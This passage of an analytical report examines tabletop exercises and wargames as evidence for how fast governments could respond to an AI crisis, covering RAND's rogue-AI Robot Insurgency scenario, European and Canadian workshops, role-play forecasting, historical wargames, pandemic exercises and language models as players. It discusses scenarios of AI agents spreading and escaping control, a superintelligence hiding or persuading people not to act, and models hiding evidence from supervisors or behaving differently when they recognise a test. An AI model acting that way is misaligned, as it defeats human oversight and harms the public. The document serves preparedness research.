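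Current and former officials filled only 17 of the 50 places, and 11 of those were in the last run. Many were well qualified, including former deputy secretaries and people from the defence, state, treasury and commerce departments and the intelligence agencies. But in the third run, nine of the 12 people advising the President were junior analysts.

It would be useful to know whether the officials in the fourth run asked different questions from the analysts in the third. Smith and colleagues mostly combine the runs, although they often say how many groups raised a point. They also made small changes to the scenario and the suggested courses of action as they went along, to sharpen the discussion, so any difference between the third and fourth runs could be due to the script as well as the people.

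### Three suspects and three responses

All four groups argued about who had launched the attack, because the best response depended on the answer:

- **China:** Participants said the attack would be an act of war. The United States would have to respond assertively and pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait.
- **Terrorists:** The United States might need a broad international coalition, preferably with China in it.
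- **A rogue AI:** The United States would need China's help quickly, to lock down networks and stop the agents from spreading.

Participants thought these options were mutually exclusive. The conflict is sharpest over China, since a government can hardly mobilise against Beijing while asking for its close cooperation. A mistake in the first week could also make the second week harder. If American forces had already moved towards Taiwan, China might not believe a sudden claim that an AI was to blame.

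Participants also looked for measures that would be worth taking whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the cyberdefences of critical infrastructure and military command systems, isolating datacentres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. RAND calls these "no-regret" options. They could save a lot of time because they don't have to wait for an answer about the culprit. Suppose that identifying the attacker takes seven days and isolating the suspect datacentres takes three (both figures are invented):

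7 + 3 = 10 days if officials wait for an answer

3 days if they start at once

These measures could still do harm, since hospitals and banks might depend on a datacentre that had been isolated. Participants said they didn't know enough about the side effects of the emergency steps they wanted to take. But not knowing whether more attacks were coming pushed them towards more aggressive and disruptive action.

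### Questions that would use up the time

The exercise's clearest result about the response window is a list of questions that a real committee would probably have to settle. Officials could answer some of them years in advance, while others depend on the crisis itself. The last column of the table is a judgment about which are which, not a finding of the exercise.

| Question | Groups that raised it | Could officials answer it beforehand? |
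|---|---|---|
| Who did this? | All four | No, but they could build the means to find out |
| Are more attacks coming? | All four | Only partly, by finding weak points |
| Can we shut down some systems without shutting down all of them? | All four | Yes |
| Which infrastructure should we disconnect first? | Not specified | Mostly |
| How much harm would our own measures do? | Not specified | Roughly |
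| How will the public react? | Two | Only partly |
| What does the AI want? | Not specified | Probably not |

The third and fourth questions are the most frustrating to face during an emergency, because the answers involve inventories and contracts that somebody could have prepared in advance. Participants had no detailed list of vulnerable infrastructure, so they used the Department of Homeland Security's general list of critical sectors instead. A committee in that position could lose days finding out what it can switch off.

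### What the participants lacked

Every group wanted to shut down selected machines and doubted that the government could do it. Officials would need to know which systems were in use and be able to reach the companies that built and operated them, some of them abroad. An off switch in software might not work on a compromised machine, so some participants wanted physical switches. Two of the groups discussed how to introduce such switches, raising concerns about security and civil rights and wondering whether so many manufacturers would cooperate.

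Participants also wanted a way to analyse an unfamiliar AI model quickly, to find out who had made or owned it, whether the attack was an accident, and how to counter it. Most of the people with the necessary skills work for private companies, so some participants suggested a standing arrangement with AI developers. In the second turn every group wanted to attack the agents, but nobody knew how. The groups' ideas ranged from isolating a single infected datacentre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics.

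All four groups wanted a back channel to Beijing that the two governments had set up before the crisis, and backup systems for services such as finance, food and health care. They also wanted a detailed response plan. Participants believed that the United States hadn't done the thinking needed to write one, let alone built the tools to carry it out.

Only one group raised the problem of secure communications, pointing out that the agents would probably have compromised much of the world's telecommunications. Yet all four groups recommended responses that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign governments and civil society. The other three seem to have made their plans without considering whether they would be able to communicate. This is a good reason to run a scenario several times, since one group can notice what the others overlook.

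In the two groups that discussed the public's role, some participants wanted civilians to help, perhaps by destroying dangerous machines. Others replied that vigilantes would wreck equipment the country needed and make the damage worse. Neither group reached agreement, and a real committee might not either.

The format makes it almost certain that participants will find gaps. RAND's notetakers listen for missing capabilities, including ones that participants only imply, and the scenario assumes that the country has about the same weak points as it does today. The first briefing also mentions that the government is considering shutting down digital systems, which may partly explain the interest in shutdowns. The more informative results are the specific obstacles people described and the points that came up in all four groups.

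### Why the week is an input

Because the script is fixed, a group that isolates every suspect datacentre on the first day gets the same second briefing as one that spends the week preparing for war with China. The exercise therefore can't show whether isolating the datacentres would have stopped the agents.

The agreement among the four runs also can't show whether a week is a realistic time for identifying the attacker, because RAND set that figure. If RAND had allowed one day or two months, all four runs would have used that figure instead.

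It is unclear whether the week counts as part of the response window. Participants had reason to suspect an AI in the first turn, but firm evidence against the AI agents arrived only in the second, when many participants thought an effective response might be nearly impossible. The window lasts at least a week if suspicion is enough to justify isolating datacentres, but officials who wait for firm evidence may have almost no time left. The officials' search for no-regret options suggests that some would act before they were sure.

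RAND could still have timed how long each group took to agree on isolating a datacentre, and compared officials with analysts. Smith and colleagues don't say how many minutes the groups spent on each question. Even those figures wouldn't show how long the hardest arguments take to resolve, because the facilitator would have to cut them off in time for the second briefing.

RAND has a good reason to fix the second turn: every group faces the same facts, so their discussions are easier to compare. In a free-play game, a group that contained the agents early might never have discussed a back channel to Beijing. The fixed script makes each group more likely to reach the problems RAND wants to study, but it also means that the group's first decisions don't affect what happens next.

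### The planned reruns

Smith and colleagues planned to run the scenario again with more carefully developed courses of action. In some sessions, participants might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the country might already have invested in protecting its infrastructure. In others, participants might criticise a finished response plan.

RAND has run many more exercises since then. When it published its first report in the series, Rich Girven, a member of the team, counted 52 runs of nine scenarios and more than 1,400 hours of players' time. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the total in the hundreds. But RAND doesn't appear to have published any results from the planned Robot Insurgency reruns, and it is unclear whether they took place.

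It would be worth rerunning the exercise with a tool that lets participants quickly identify the attacker. If they still spent most of the session arguing about China, better technical analysis would be less useful than the first four groups expected. If they moved straight to containment, that would support investing in that analysis. The reruns would not show how many days the tool would save, because the designers would have to decide how fast it worked.

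### When people disagree about how long they have

Another RAND scenario provides more direct evidence about time. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs in which the committee learns that China has begun a $200 billion programme to build AGI within 12 months. In the second turn, a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for direct support.

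Participants' advice depended on how much time they thought they had to act, which depended on what they meant by AGI. Those who thought the first country to build it would gain an important advantage recommended a more aggressive response, which would require the government to bypass its usual procedures. Participants who were more worried about safety than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of America's advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing.

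The same thing could easily happen after the discovery of a misaligned system, although none of this involves such a discovery. Committee members could read the same evidence and disagree about how much time they had. Those who thought they had days would want to skip the legal review and the consultation between departments. That would save time but also remove some of the people most likely to notice that the government was responding to the wrong problem. A false belief that time is short can therefore do harm.

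A key question for these participants was whether being first with AGI brings a lasting advantage. They wanted the government to be able to assess that quickly, and to check a company's claim to have built AGI. Neither question is easy to settle during a crisis, and both affect how long other decisions can wait.

### When a problem becomes a crisis

RAND Europe used the same method with cabinets instead of the Principals Committee, in exercises developed with the UK AI Security Institute and Mila, an AI research institute in Quebec. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports on one session each in Germany, the Netherlands and France. Each session had 15 to 20 senior officials, who made up the majority of participants.

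In the scenario, criminals use a model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly backed and funded the company that made it. In the second turn, another developer releases an equally capable model with few safeguards, and anyone can download it. Whatever influence the government had over the first company is now of little use.

Participants had no agreed threshold at which a series of AI incidents becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. They also had to rely on the developer to judge how dangerous the model was, and the developer had an interest in playing down the risk. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong company.

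This scenario is about criminals misusing AI, but all three problems could also delay the response to a misaligned system. The lack of a threshold fits what Somani and colleagues found in the AI industry's own safety frameworks. A threshold is also one of the easier things to prepare. A government could decide in advance, for example, that any AI system copying itself outside its developer's control will trigger a cabinet meeting within 12 hours. That rule might sometimes cause a false alarm, but ministers wouldn't have to debate whether to meet.

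Shamir and colleagues also conclude that international negotiations were too slow during the crisis. This is harder to interpret because the participants all belonged to the same imaginary cabinet and had no foreign government to negotiate with. The conclusion probably reflects experienced officials' judgment about how long such talks take, compared with a timetable the designers had chosen. The exercise didn't test that judgment, though it may well be right.

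The largest of RAND's published series of exercises has less to do with correcting an AI system. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, the accidental release of a virus designed with AI causes a pandemic, and governments and other groups race to obtain similar weapons. Participants disagreed about whether AI merely makes biological threats worse or changes them completely, and about whether to restrict AI models or focus on the people who might misuse them. Their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning.

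Early warning is a sensible way to gain time because the response can start earlier without anyone having to decide faster. The Viral Uplift exercises support the general case for early warning. But they provide very little evidence about how early a warning of misalignment could come, because a system that detects an unusual virus wouldn't detect a model that hides its goals.

### The Canadian workshop

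In March 2025, about 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa for a day to discuss possible futures for AI. The hosts were the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, and the Privy Council Office, which supports the prime minister and cabinet. Cass-Beggs and da Mota write in *AI National Security Scenarios* that participants received a background paper beforehand and discussed its scenarios in groups.

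The organisers combined five rates of AI progress, two levels of human control and three arrangements of leading developers:

5 × 2 × 3 = 30 possible scenarios

They selected a handful of futures that raised neglected security problems. One was about a rogue superintelligence, and the paper stated that once such a system exists and can outthink humanity, it is "most likely too late to stop it". Participants who discussed this future expected events to move "much faster than decision makers could make decisions". They considered global electromagnetic pulse attacks but acknowledged that these could cause mass starvation. They concluded that preventing a rogue superintelligence from existing was most important.

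That conclusion may be correct, but it follows almost directly from the paper's assumption. If it is too late to respond once the system appears, only prevention can work. The organisers also left out the stage at which AI is about as capable as people, because they expected superintelligence to follow almost at once. In *AI 2027*, researchers find the evidence against Agent-4 during that stage, while a committee still has time to stop it. The workshop therefore skipped the months in which a response would be most likely to succeed.

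The paper did recommend emergency plans to detect a rogue superintelligence early and to isolate or destroy the datacentre containing it, but it warned that the system might hide or persuade people not to act. In the closing discussion, several participants suggested looking for things that a superintelligence would be bad at, instead of assuming that nobody could beat it at anything. Others asked for as much warning as possible, with specific measurements that would trigger specific responses. These comments are more informative than the agreement that it would be too late, because the participants were adding to the paper or questioning it.

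### Do these exercises prepare anyone?

Girven describes the aim of RAND's programme as "not prediction but preparedness". On this view, it doesn't matter much whether the week in the Robot Insurgency is realistic. Officials who have argued about who launched an imaginary attack should recognise the problem sooner in a real one. They may also have met some of the people they would need to call.

This is plausible, and two hours is not much time to ask of someone who might one day sit on the real committee. But participants practise only a first discussion, in which they diagnose a problem, argue about options and make a recommendation to a President who does not reply. As in free-play games, they skip the legal and practical work of carrying out a decision, which might take longer than the meeting.

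The exercises also leave out many of the people who would do that work. For the Robot Insurgency, RAND looked for outside participants in universities and think tanks, but the groups kept concluding that they would need help from AI companies. RAND's *Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026) begins to address this gap. It draws partly on five other tabletop exercises to examine what businesses and civil society could do, because governments alone are unlikely to manage the risks in time. Somani and colleagues recommend that AI developers set up procedures for escalating an incident and hold regular training exercises to make sure the procedures work. Such an exercise would test a company's own staff on a plan they are supposed to use.

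*Red Kraken* describes an exercise that the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, ran with members of two House of Representatives committees. A bipartisan group played the United States, and an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations played China. An opponent like this could make players deal with the consequences of their first move, which RAND's exercise can't do because its second turn is fixed. But the players were members of Congress, who wouldn't run the response to a real cyberattack.

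Preparation is easier to demonstrate when an exercise leads to a plan and a second exercise tests it. SecurityWeek reported that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, planned to use lessons from an exercise on AI security incidents to write a guide for cooperation between government and industry, then test the guide in a second exercise. A similar follow-up to the Robot Insurgency would be to set up the back channel to Beijing or compile the list of systems to disconnect, then see whether a new group could use it. The benefit would no longer depend on former participants remembering a two-hour meeting or still being in office.

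Neither Girven nor Smith and colleagues report any measure of how participants performed later. RAND could get one by inviting 40 officials and randomly choosing 20 to play the Robot Insurgency. Six months later, all 40 would face a different crisis in small groups. Judges who didn't know who had played before would record how soon each group took its first protective step and whether it checked its communications.

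The second crisis should sometimes have a human culprit, because participants who have seen an AI turn out to be responsible may be too quick to suspect one when the attacker is a foreign government. They might also conclude that identifying a rogue AI takes about a week. Nothing in the exercise supports that figure, and a facilitator could prevent the misunderstanding by telling them at the end that RAND chose it.

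## Exercises that can be checked against real outcomes

Nobody has yet had to correct a misaligned superintelligence, so there is no real crisis to compare the AI exercises with. Exercises in other fields can be compared with real events. Researchers have asked role-players to predict how real disputes ended and have reviewed old wargames after the wars they simulated, and a pandemic began soon after exercises about one. In these cases, the players often made the same decisions as the people they represented, but the designers' assumptions about the world were often wrong.

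### Predicting how real disputes ended

In *Forecasting decisions in conflict situations* (2002), forecasting researcher Kesten Green tested whether acting out a dispute predicts its outcome better than asking an expert does. He used six real conflicts that participants were unlikely to recognise, including a nurses' strike and a pay dispute in American football. Everyone received the same description of each conflict and the same list of possible decisions.

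The 290 unaided judges read the description and chose the decision they thought most likely. Twenty-one game theorists, who study the mathematics of strategic choice, did the same. The 933 role-players, mostly students, each played one person in the dispute. They negotiated in groups until they reached a decision or ran out of time, usually within an hour, and that decision counted as the group's forecast. The role-players were right 64% of the time, the game theorists 37% and the unaided judges 28%, compared with 27% for random guessing.

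Some commentators suspected that other kinds of conflict would suit game theorists better. In *Game theory, simulated interaction, and unaided judgement for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, Green (2005) therefore added three conflicts of kinds that game theorists had chosen to analyse in their own work. He also dropped one of the original six, about a drug company's board, because nobody in the role-play had represented the company's customers. The game theorists had done better on that conflict than on any of the others.

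| Conflict | Guessing | Unaided judges | Game theorists | Role-players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch artists and their government | 17% | 5% | 6% | 29% |
| Football players and team owners | 25% | 13% | 29% | 60% |
| Appliance maker and supermarkets | 33% | 15% | 23% | 75% |
| Telephone company takeover | 25% | 29% | 0% | 40% |
| Managers choosing a steel investment | 33% | 35% | 22% | 59% |
| Employee's grievance over her pay grade | 25% | 35% | 43% | 60% |
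| Iraq and Syria over the Euphrates | 33% | 51% | 75% | 90% |
| Nurses' strike | 33% | 64% | 50% | 82% |
| Average | 28% | 31% | 31% | 62% |

The game theorists now did no better than students using their own judgment. The role-play groups' most common decision was correct in seven of the eight conflicts, all except the artists' protest. Before giving talks on the subject, Green and his colleague Scott Armstrong asked 77 academics, students and practitioners how accurate they expected each method to be. The median guesses were 50% for game theorists and 40% for role-players.

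Critics have questioned what the comparison measures. According to *Game Theory, Game Theorists, University Students, Role-Playing, and Forecasting Ability* (2016), a blogger's summary of the debate, Bolton objected that designing a good role-play already requires some knowledge of game theory. Green acknowledges there is no evidence his game theorists built formal models, so he may have tested the people rather than the theory. The sample was also small, at eight conflicts, and much of the role-play data came from Armstrong's earlier studies. In his reply to the commentators, *Embroiled in a conflict*, Green maintained that none of their concerns threatened his conclusion, but he welcomed the idea that supporters of game theory might repeat the work.

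A more serious problem for anyone using the method is that Green compiled most of the lists of possible decisions after the conflicts were over, so those lists were sure to include something close to what happened. Officials preparing for an AI crisis would have to write their lists beforehand and might leave out what actually happens.

Acting out the roles seems to be important. In Green's *Role Thinking*, 27 naval postgraduate students tried to put themselves in each party's position without acting, and they were right 31% of the time, about the same as guessing. People writing a scenario do much the same thing when they ask how a president would react to a memo, so a game is probably a better guide to that reaction. In Green's thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, forecasters who systematically compared a conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time, which was better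 than unaided thought.

Green's results are the best evidence that role-play can predict real outcomes, but they cover only part of what happens in a response window. His participants had accurate descriptions of disputes between ordinary people and organisations, whereas a description of an AI crisis would be a guess. A student can also imagine what a nurses' negotiator wants, but nobody has comparable experience to draw on when playing Agent-4.

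The experiments also predicted which decision would be made, but not how long it would take. Most of the groups in the nurses' strike experiment were students, who typically finished in 45 minutes to an hour. Two groups included real negotiators, managers and mediators, and neither had reached an agreement after an hour and a half. When asked what they thought would have happened, both groups chose the correct decision. Experience made these groups slower but didn't change the answer, which suggests that a game with inexperienced players could predict the right decision while underestimating how long it would take.

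### Old wargames and the wars that followed

Designers of military wargames usually have to guess at the situation they describe. In 2020 John Curry, a wargame historian who has republished many declassified games, reviewed a sample of these guesses and found serious errors in games from the 1890s to the 2010s.

In its 1896 war game rules, the British War Office warned players that a frontal attack on artillery would be costly but told them not to consider it impracticable. The Charge of the Light Brigade had shown the problem 42 years earlier, when the cavalry reached the guns but then had to retreat, having gained nothing for their losses. During the Cold War, designers of different rulebooks gave apparently the same tank shot anything from a 6% to a 96% chance of success. At most one of those figures could be right, and a player using a single rulebook could not know how much the others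 differed.

One of Curry's examples is about how long a war could last. By 1980 a Soviet tank division had about 1,500 supply vehicles and needed more than 1,000 tons of supplies a day to attack. Before 1973 it had only about 250 vehicles. Curry concludes that if NATO had stood and fought, the Soviet attack would have run out of supplies in about three days. He found no sign that the professional games of the time accounted for this, although most of the larger ones are still classified or lost. A designer who left out the trucks could get every battle right and still misjudge by weeks how long the attack could last. An AI game that leaves out the time needed to find alternative computers for hospitals and banks could go wrong in the same way.

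Curry found that modern computer trainers also misrepresent time, making responses look faster than they would be. In one trainer, soldiers sitting in the same classroom pass on orders faster than they could in the field, and they regroup sooner after storming a building because nobody is deafened or covered in dust. In another, a brigade of 3,000 responded to an order as quickly as a platoon of 30.

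It can take years to find out whether a game's assumptions were wrong. Curry criticises a 2003 board game about Ukraine for assuming that Russia would send about 150,000 troops, because the fighting that began in 2014 was much smaller. Two years after his review, Russia invaded with a force of at least that size. But the game's other main assumption, that NATO would immediately send an equal force, was wrong.

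Curry nevertheless thinks that professional wargames are extremely useful. They let leaders practise decisions, see a conflict from the enemy's side and learn which information they would need. Admiral Nimitz, who commanded the US Pacific Fleet in the Second World War, said that the Naval War College's games had prepared the Navy for everything except kamikaze attacks. This was an overstatement, because the rules also had the wrong range for Japan's best torpedo. But years of thinking about a Pacific war still helped the officers, even where the rules were wrong. Curry chose his cases to show that errors occur, so they can't establish how common errors are.

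### Two pandemic exercises before COVID-19

Pandemic exercises provide the closest available test of whether exercises prepare governments for emergencies, because COVID-19 began within a few years of two large exercises.

In October 2016 the British government held Exercise Cygnus, a three-day simulation of a severe flu pandemic. The organisers concluded that the country's preparedness was "not currently sufficient" for a severe pandemic with a nationwide impact, Peters reported in *Lloyd*, an article for the local government magazine *The MJ*. The COVID-19 inquiry later heard that central government had kept the lessons secret from local authorities, which would have had to act on many of them. By mid-2020, the government had completed only eight of the exercise's 22 recommendations. Preparations for leaving the European Union without a deal had taken staff away from the work.

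The scenario also limited what Cygnus could reveal. It began several weeks into a flu pandemic, when the virus had already spread across the country, so the players concentrated on coping with the sick and the dead and had no reason to practise stopping the virus. Participants in Alice, a smaller exercise about a coronavirus earlier in 2016, did raise quarantine and contact tracing, but the national strategy was still about flu.

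The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *The resilience and preparedness of the United Kingdom* (2024) strongly criticises that strategy, which the government had not updated since 2011 and virtually abandoned when COVID-19 arrived. Officials had planned separately for flu pandemics and for small outbreaks of dangerous new diseases, and COVID-19 was neither. Testing, tracing and isolating people was routine for small outbreaks, but nobody had prepared to do it for a whole country. George Osborne, who ran the Treasury until 2016, told the inquiry that the department had made no plans for asking the whole population to stay at home for months. He said that nobody had thought a lockdown possible until China imposed one.

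In 2019 the US Department of Health and Human Services ran Crimson Contagion, a series of exercises that ended that August. In the scenario, travellers bring a new flu virus from China, and it kills 586,000 Americans. Participants from federal agencies, 12 states and many hospitals found that agencies disagreed about who was in charge, that there was no clear source of money for the response, and that the country couldn't make enough masks and other protective equipment. All three problems occurred in the COVID-19 pandemic in 2020. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, added the department's leadership of public health emergencies to its list of high-risk programmes, partly because roles were still unclear.

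The American organisers had little time to act on what they learned. They finished a draft report in October 2019, and doctors confirmed the first US case of COVID-19 in January 2020. President Trump had signed an order in September to improve the production of flu vaccines, but a new factory for masks or vaccines takes much longer than four months to build. More time would have helped the Americans, but time alone isn't enough. The British government had more than three years after Cygnus and still left most of the work unfinished.

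Both exercises identified real weaknesses, which is good evidence for using exercises to check whether a plan would work. They were much less reliable guides to which emergency to expect. Patrick Vallance, the government's former chief scientific adviser, argued at the inquiry that nobody can keep a specific response ready for every emergency, but that some general capabilities are useful in most of them. For AI, these might include the secure communications and lists of critical datacentres that RAND's participants wanted.

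The UK Covid-19 Inquiry also recommended a national pandemic exercise at least every three years, with a report published within three months and an action plan naming who will do what. The government held such an exercise, called Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. The lessons of Cygnus were ignored, which is harder to do when there is a public deadline.

### When organisers overrule a result

Sometimes the people in charge reject an unwelcome result during the exercise itself. In the summer of 2002, the US Joint Forces Command ran Millennium Challenge, a combined war game and live exercise that cost about $250 million. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the enemy, or Red, side. He expected the American, or Blue, side to strike first, so he attacked before it could. He sent orders by motorcycle courier to avoid interception and overwhelmed the fleet with missiles and small boats,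 sinking 16 ships, including an aircraft carrier.

The organisers brought the ships back and continued, which was reasonable because thousands of troops were waiting to take part in the live exercise. But the organisers then told Red to expose its air defences and stopped it from attacking some of the arriving troops. Van Riper gave up his command in protest, and Blue won. Officials had presented the exercise as support for their new ideas about fighting, but Joint Forces Command acknowledged in its own report that the restrictions on Red had in effect scripted the ending. Blue's victory was therefore largely determined by the organisers, unlike the earlier sinking of the fleet, which resulted from the play itself.

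Restoring a ship is sometimes justified. Rubel defends the Japanese umpires who did so in a rehearsal for the Battle of Midway in 1942. Their dice had given bombers an extremely unlikely hit on a carrier, and the umpires didn't want luck to decide the game. Their mistake was to ignore somebody's question about what would happen if American carriers ambushed the Japanese fleet while it was attacking Midway. Taking that possibility seriously would have meant giving up a plan that depended on surprise, and the planners had no time to write another. They didn't even order extra searches of the area from which an ambush might come.

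Rubel calls results like this "whispers", because people can easily miss or dismiss them. Green describes an example from New Zealand, where executives at Contact Energy acted out how its competitors would behave in a new electricity market. The behaviour was so unlike what they expected that they ignored it, but a manager later said the role-play had correctly predicted what happened. An AI company could likewise dismiss the result of an exercise in which its own safety team failed to get a warning to the chief executive.

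### Telling knowledge from "valid-looking garbage"

Rubel warns that a war game can produce "valid-looking garbage", and that most organisations have no agreed way to recognise it. He recommends treating the record of a game as a kind of artificial military history. An analyst should establish what happened, trace each event back to the players' decisions and the umpires' rulings, and only then judge whether the decisions were good.

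Umpires' decisions can change what a game's result means. In Rubel's example, several ships of the same type sink in two different games, but in the second the umpires sank them deliberately to see how the players would handle the reports. The repeated losses could therefore be mistaken for evidence that the ships have a weakness. Similarly, if an AI escapes in two games, an analyst should ask whether it outwitted the players in both or whether a facilitator made it escape to create a crisis.

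Other errors come from what Rubel calls game artifacts, faults in the simulation that break the link between cause and effect. An umpire might read the wrong table, or a screen might show a unit in the wrong place. A bored or annoyed player who stops trying to win can have the same effect. Nobody can excuse such faults afterwards as the confusion of real war unless the designers meant to include that confusion.

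Games can establish some facts much more firmly than others. In one game about homeland security, a state's emergency agency learned that federal help would not arrive unless the state formally asked for it. This was true of American procedures regardless of what happened in the game. An exercise about AI could establish facts just as firmly, such as whether a company has a working phone number for the official who can order a shutdown.

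Downes-Martin, Anderson and colleagues (2017), in *Validity and Utility of Wargaming*, consider games that deceive on purpose. Their working group of experienced wargamers argues that the opposite of a good game is one that appears valid and leads a decision maker to choose badly. They identify three risk factors from cases of scientific fraud that also exist in wargaming: people think they already know the answer, their careers depend on it, and nobody expects to reproduce the result exactly. All three could easily apply to an exercise about AI risk, whether the organisers want to show that the danger is urgent or that their company has it under control.

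They recommend independent reviewers and insist that Blue must be able to lose. They would let the organisation that pays for the game play the enemy, but never its own side or the umpire. In an AI game, this might mean asking a company's executives to play the misaligned system. Organisers who want to show how dangerous AI is need instead to give the humans a real chance to win.

### One change across 115 teams

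Some organisers already run experimental wargames, which change one condition at a time. For *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023), Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the International Crisis Wargame with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team acted as the cabinet of a fictional country in a territorial dispute with an equally strong nuclear neighbour.

The organisers randomly gave each team one of four briefings about cyberattacks on nuclear command systems. Some teams were told they could disable their neighbour's system, some that their neighbour could disable theirs, some were told both, and the rest neither. Every team faced the same two crises, the second more serious than the first. No opponent responded to the teams' decisions, so all the teams could start the second crisis from the same point.

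In the second crisis, 21% of teams with only the cyber weapon used nuclear weapons, as did 11% of teams with both the cyber weapon and the weakness. No team without the cyber weapon did so, although many researchers had expected that fear of losing control of its nuclear weapons would lead a country to use them first. Players with only the weakness often said it had made them more cautious, because they doubted their nuclear weapons would work. But some teams tried to protect themselves by letting lower-ranking commanders, or even automatic systems, launch nuclear weapons, which could make an accidental war more likely.

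A rough calculation shows how strong this evidence is. With about 29 teams in each group, the percentages correspond to about nine teams using nuclear weapons, all of them among the half with the cyber weapon. If the cyber weapon made no difference, the chance of all nine falling in that half would be about:

0.5⁹ = 0.002, or 1 in 500

The cyber weapon therefore almost certainly affected the players. It is harder to tell whether it would affect a real cabinet, because the players spent about three hours on two invented countries, and the researchers deliberately made the weapon more powerful than a real one was likely to be.

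An AI version could give every team the memo about Agent-4 and change only China's position, placing it two months behind for half the teams and a year behind for the others. If the teams with the one-year lead voted to stop Agent-4 much more often, that would show that China's position affected the vote.

### What repeated games can show

Suppose that an organiser runs the same AI game several times and the humans fail every time. If their true chance of success in the game is p, the chance that they fail in all n games is:

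(1 − p)ⁿ

The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which such a run of failures would have only a 5% chance of happening:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Games, all ending in failure | Highest plausible chance of success |
|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 25 | 11% |
| 43 | 7% |

Four failures in a row are consistent with a game that people win half the time, so they are weaker evidence than they may seem. A run of 43 failures would show clearly that success in the game is rare. Both examples are hypothetical, though organisers have run AI exercises in series of about these sizes.

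In the nuclear experiment, none of the roughly 29 teams with only the weakness used nuclear weapons. By the same formula, the highest plausible rate for that group is about 10%. That is close to the 11% among teams with both the weapon and the weakness, so the difference between the two groups could easily be chance.

The calculation assumes that the games are independent, meaning that once you know the shared rules, the result of one game doesn't help you predict the next. Games are rarely independent. The same three facilitators ran all 43 games of Intelligence Rising in the published review, and players who hear how an earlier game ended may copy its strategy or avoid it. Because of such links, 43 games can provide much less information than 43 independent ones would.

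Running more games also can't correct a wrong rule. Suppose an emergency shutdown would really work half the time, but the designers let it work only when a player rolls a six. In 1,000 attempts, the organisers would probably find a success rate between 14% and 19%. More attempts would bring their estimate closer to 17%, the chance of rolling a six, and not to the real 50%.

### Language models as players

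Researchers already use language models as players, which makes it cheap to run a game thousands of times. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three recent models play national leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used a tactical nuclear weapon in about 95% of the games, and no model ever chose to give in. One model was much more restrained when the game had no fixed deadline. A deadline may also have affected the Intelligence Rising players who refused to postpone a launch, since their session was nearing its end.

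Human leaders would not necessarily behave this way. Most of the human teams in the International Crisis Wargame avoided nuclear weapons even in the second crisis, although the two games are too different for a direct comparison. Max Lamparth and colleagues made a direct comparison in *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by giving 214 national security experts and several language models the same crisis between the United States and China. The humans and the models broadly agreed, but they differed on important individual actions. The models also argued far too little when they acted out a team's discussion, and telling them that a player was a pacifist or an aggressive sociopath made no significant difference. A game about response time needs players who disagree, because an argument between a safety researcher and an executive over a memo could use up much of the time available to correct a mistake.

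Large numbers of runs can also give a false sense of certainty. Copies of one model share its habits, so a thousand runs are nowhere near a thousand independent opinions. Statisticians estimate the loss from the correlation between results, written ρ, which is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they are all the same. With an invented correlation of 0.1, the equivalent number of independent runs is:

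1,000 ÷ (1 + 999 × 0.1) = about 10

If all 1,000 runs ended in failure, the highest plausible chance of success would be 0.3% by the simple formula. If those runs were equivalent to only ten independent ones, it would be about 26%. Using several models would help, but companies train their models on much of the same text, so the models may make the same mistakes.

Maik Larooij and Petter Törnberg's review *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) found that researchers often judged simulations of social behaviour by whether the behaviour seemed believable. Researchers could test models better with Green's method, by giving them real disputes that began after their training ended, having them act out each one, and comparing their decisions with what happened. A model whose decisions matched the real ones would be a good substitute for students in a game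 about ordinary politics, but this wouldn't show that it could predict how a cabinet would react to a misaligned AI.

Language models have one advantage over human players in the role of the AI. If a model hides evidence from its supervisors during a game, researchers have observed a real AI system doing so, whereas a human player is only guessing at what an AI might do. But the model may recognise that it is in a game and behave differently outside it, and a current model can't show what a much more capable one would try. To learn about response windows from games played by models, researchers would need to check the models' behaviour in games against their behaviour in real work.

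## Which parts of an AI scenario can be measured

Anyone writing an AI scenario has to make assumptions about the present as well as the future, such as how fast AI systems improve and how long a company takes to notice that one has misbehaved. Researchers and companies have begun to measure both, and on questions like these, one good measurement is more informative than many more scenario exercises.

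### How fast the models are improving

The most direct evidence about speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

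The published evidence is mainly Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many tests into one number. Since October 2025 that number has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the scores give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to tests than its rivals' are. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

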